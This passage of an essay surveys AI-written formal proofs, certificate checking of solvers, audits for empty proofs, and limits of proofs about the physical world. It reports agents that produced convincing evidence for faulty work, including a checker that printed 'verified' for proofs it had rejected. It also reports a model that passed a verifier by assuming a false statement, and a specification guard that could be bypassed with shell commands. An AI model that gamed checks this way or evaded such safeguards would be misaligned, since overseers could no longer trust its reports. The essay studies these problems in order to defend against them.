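Both forecasters expect specifications to become the hard part. Kleppmann asks how anyone will know that the proven properties are the ones they cared about, though he thinks writing a specification is still much easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura suggests writing a slow, simple program that is obviously correct and having AI prove that a fast program always gives the same answer. This would work for picking the cheapest flight from a list, but not for finding a hotel that a customer will like, because nobody can write even the slow program for that task.

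Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the shift has already happened. They find AI-written proofs very good at exposing bugs, but do not think a language model working alone can yet settle whether the code is correct. One reason is that an agent may choose a specification because it is convenient to prove. De Moura explains that the agent chose the 1-gigabyte limit in the lean-zip theorem because it was enough to complete the proof, not for any reason related to compression. That limit is harmless and easy to see, but a similar choice in a long specification could go unnoticed.

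De Moura also expects verified components to work together reliably if they share a specification. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found are a reason for caution, because most were at the interface between verified and unverified code. This concern will weaken if proofs cover more of the surrounding software.

### Rechecking the work of agents and solvers

De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) assumes instead that agents may exploit any weakness in the system that evaluates them. An agent could weaken the specification, hide an unproved assumption or take advantage of a bug in the verifier.

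Many verifiers do not check a proof. Verus, a verifier for programs in the Rust language, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas, then uses a solver called z3 to determine whether any case violates the specification. If z3 finds a violation, it can give an example that anyone can check. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, and z3 has had dozens of bugs that could make such a result wrong.

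Philipp's remedy is to make the solver produce a certificate, a list of reasoning steps for a small verified checker. Suppose a solver claims that no choice of true or false for *x* and *y* satisfies all four of these rules:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate needs two steps. If *x* were false, rule 1 would require *y* and rule 2 would forbid it, so *x* must be true. But if *x* is true, rule 3 requires *y* and rule 4 forbids it, so no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four rules. Because the certificate lists the rules used in each step, the checker doesn't have to search for them.

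AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which the system then protected against changes by the agents. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built a slow checker derived from a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle and a fast one in Rust. A separate agent reran every test before the system accepted new work.

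| What the solver answered | Certificates accepted | Speed of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with true-or-false variables, as above | 206 of 206, up to 4.6 gigabytes | Equal to the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread, and 0.38 of its time on eight |
| Verus's questions about 20 Rust packages | 3,726 of 3,726 | 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for Verus's own run |
| Rule-based search and planning problems | 15,662 of 15,693 | Fast checker 30 to 45 times as fast as the slow one on the largest proof |

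The timings come from one busy laptop, and the 20 Rust packages were the project's own code, so the perfect score on them may not carry over to other programs. Still, the results show that rechecking a solver need not be slow. The work also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One of those solvers produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given.

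Several times, the agents produced convincing evidence for faulty work. One program, which checked part of Verus's translation into formulas, reported full success in every round of testing. But four of six independent reviews found errors in its rules, and one reviewer wrote a false proof that passed every check. In another case, swapping two commands made a verified checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The altered program still passed verification, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp cannot tell from these cases whether the agents made honest mistakes or were gaming the tests.

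Philipp then planted defects to find out which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. For example, the system stopped agents from changing a protected specification with editing tools but not with ordinary shell commands. Philipp closed all six gaps, but the safeguards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

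The trusted base no longer includes the solvers, the certificates or the agents' own reports. It still includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the programs that read input and print verdicts, the tools that protect specifications, and the part of Verus that reads Rust code. That part has three known bugs, each of which can let a false statement pass. These bugs do not affect Philipp's guarantee because a checker independent of Verus must also accept each certificate.

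People must still judge whether the specifications are adequate. The specification for one checker requires only that it never accept an invalid certificate. A version that secretly rejected some valid certificates would still meet that specification, just as a payment tool that refuses every request stays within budget.

### How audits catch empty proofs

An agent that cannot prove a theorem may submit a file that compiles without proving it. Philipp cites a system whose model learned to pass a verifier by assuming a false statement, from which anything follows. In another system, filters rejected 12% of the proposed proofs as unsafe. An audit can catch most such submissions by combining several checks:

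- Compare the theorem and all its definitions with a protected copy, in case the agent changed them. The Airlock avoids this problem by writing the statement itself.
- List every axiom and unfinished step that the proof depends on, and reject any that the delegator has not approved.
- Rebuild the proof from scratch where the agent cannot interfere, preferably with a second checker.
- Test the specification on examples that it should accept and reject, in case it is trivially true or its assumptions contradict each other.

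A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the list of axioms is useful. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case where Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for cutting a piece out of a text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as correct. But the list of axioms contained an extra entry, which showed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its proof checker. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

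A list of axioms cannot reveal an error in the proof checker itself. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reported such an error in August, which allowed a malicious program to make Lean's kernel accept false statements such as 0 = 1 without any extra axiom. The best protection is a second, independently written checker, which is unlikely to contain the same error.

A system that produces proofs can also audit them. In *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a main agent splits a theorem into parts, and Rocq confirms that proving the parts would prove the theorem. Other agents then prove the parts, and the system audits the finished proof before accepting it.

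### Proofs about the physical world

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can help with what agents do outside computers. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proofs could constrain even an AI system far more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. AI would find the proofs, and people would only have to check them with simple programs. Secure hardware would refuse to run a program or carry out a risky action without a proof that it met a safety specification.

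Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting the proof's symbols to that world. He doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats accurately enough, or measure the starting conditions such a model would need. People would also have to keep inspecting the equipment, because a proof cannot show that a machine still matches its description.

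A delivery robot that must stop before it hits a person standing in its way illustrates the problem. If the robot moves at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and slows down at rate *b*, then

`stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)`

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 0.7 metres to stop. An engineer can therefore prove that it will stop in time if it brakes 1 metre from a person. But if a wet floor reduces the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2.2 metres and hits the person, even though the proof is still valid for the braking it assumed.

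Supporters of the approach accept that models are approximate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) proposes guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world, which can limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. Nora Ammann defended this position in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The robot's engineer could assume the wettest plausible floor and make the robot brake 2.5 metres away, but the robot would then make more unnecessary stops.

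The engineer could also check the model while the robot is running. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method derives a monitor from a proven model. The monitor compares the robot's actual movements with the model and starts a fallback, such as slowing down, when the two no longer match. This works only if the monitor detects the mismatch early enough. If it detects the effect of the wet floor when the robot is 1 metre from a person, the robot cannot stop in time.

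Proofs about timing are a more favourable case. Liu and colleagues work on theorems that guarantee that tasks on a processor will meet their deadlines, given a model of the processor and of how much time each task needs. Engineers can measure both far better than the spread of a disease or the behaviour of a crowd. But designers can model even a simple environment wrongly, as Chapar's did when they assumed that a computer network would never lose a message.

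The dispute is therefore mainly about harms that nobody can define or measure well. Proving that an AI system will never help create a dangerous virus would require a formal definition of a dangerous virus and a reliable model of its effects on people. A more modest proof could show that a DNA-synthesis machine refuses every order that lacks a signed approval from a biosafety board. This proof needs no model of biology because it concerns only the machine's control program. The board's experts would have to judge which orders are dangerous, and the guarantee would fail if anyone could bypass the program to operate the machine.
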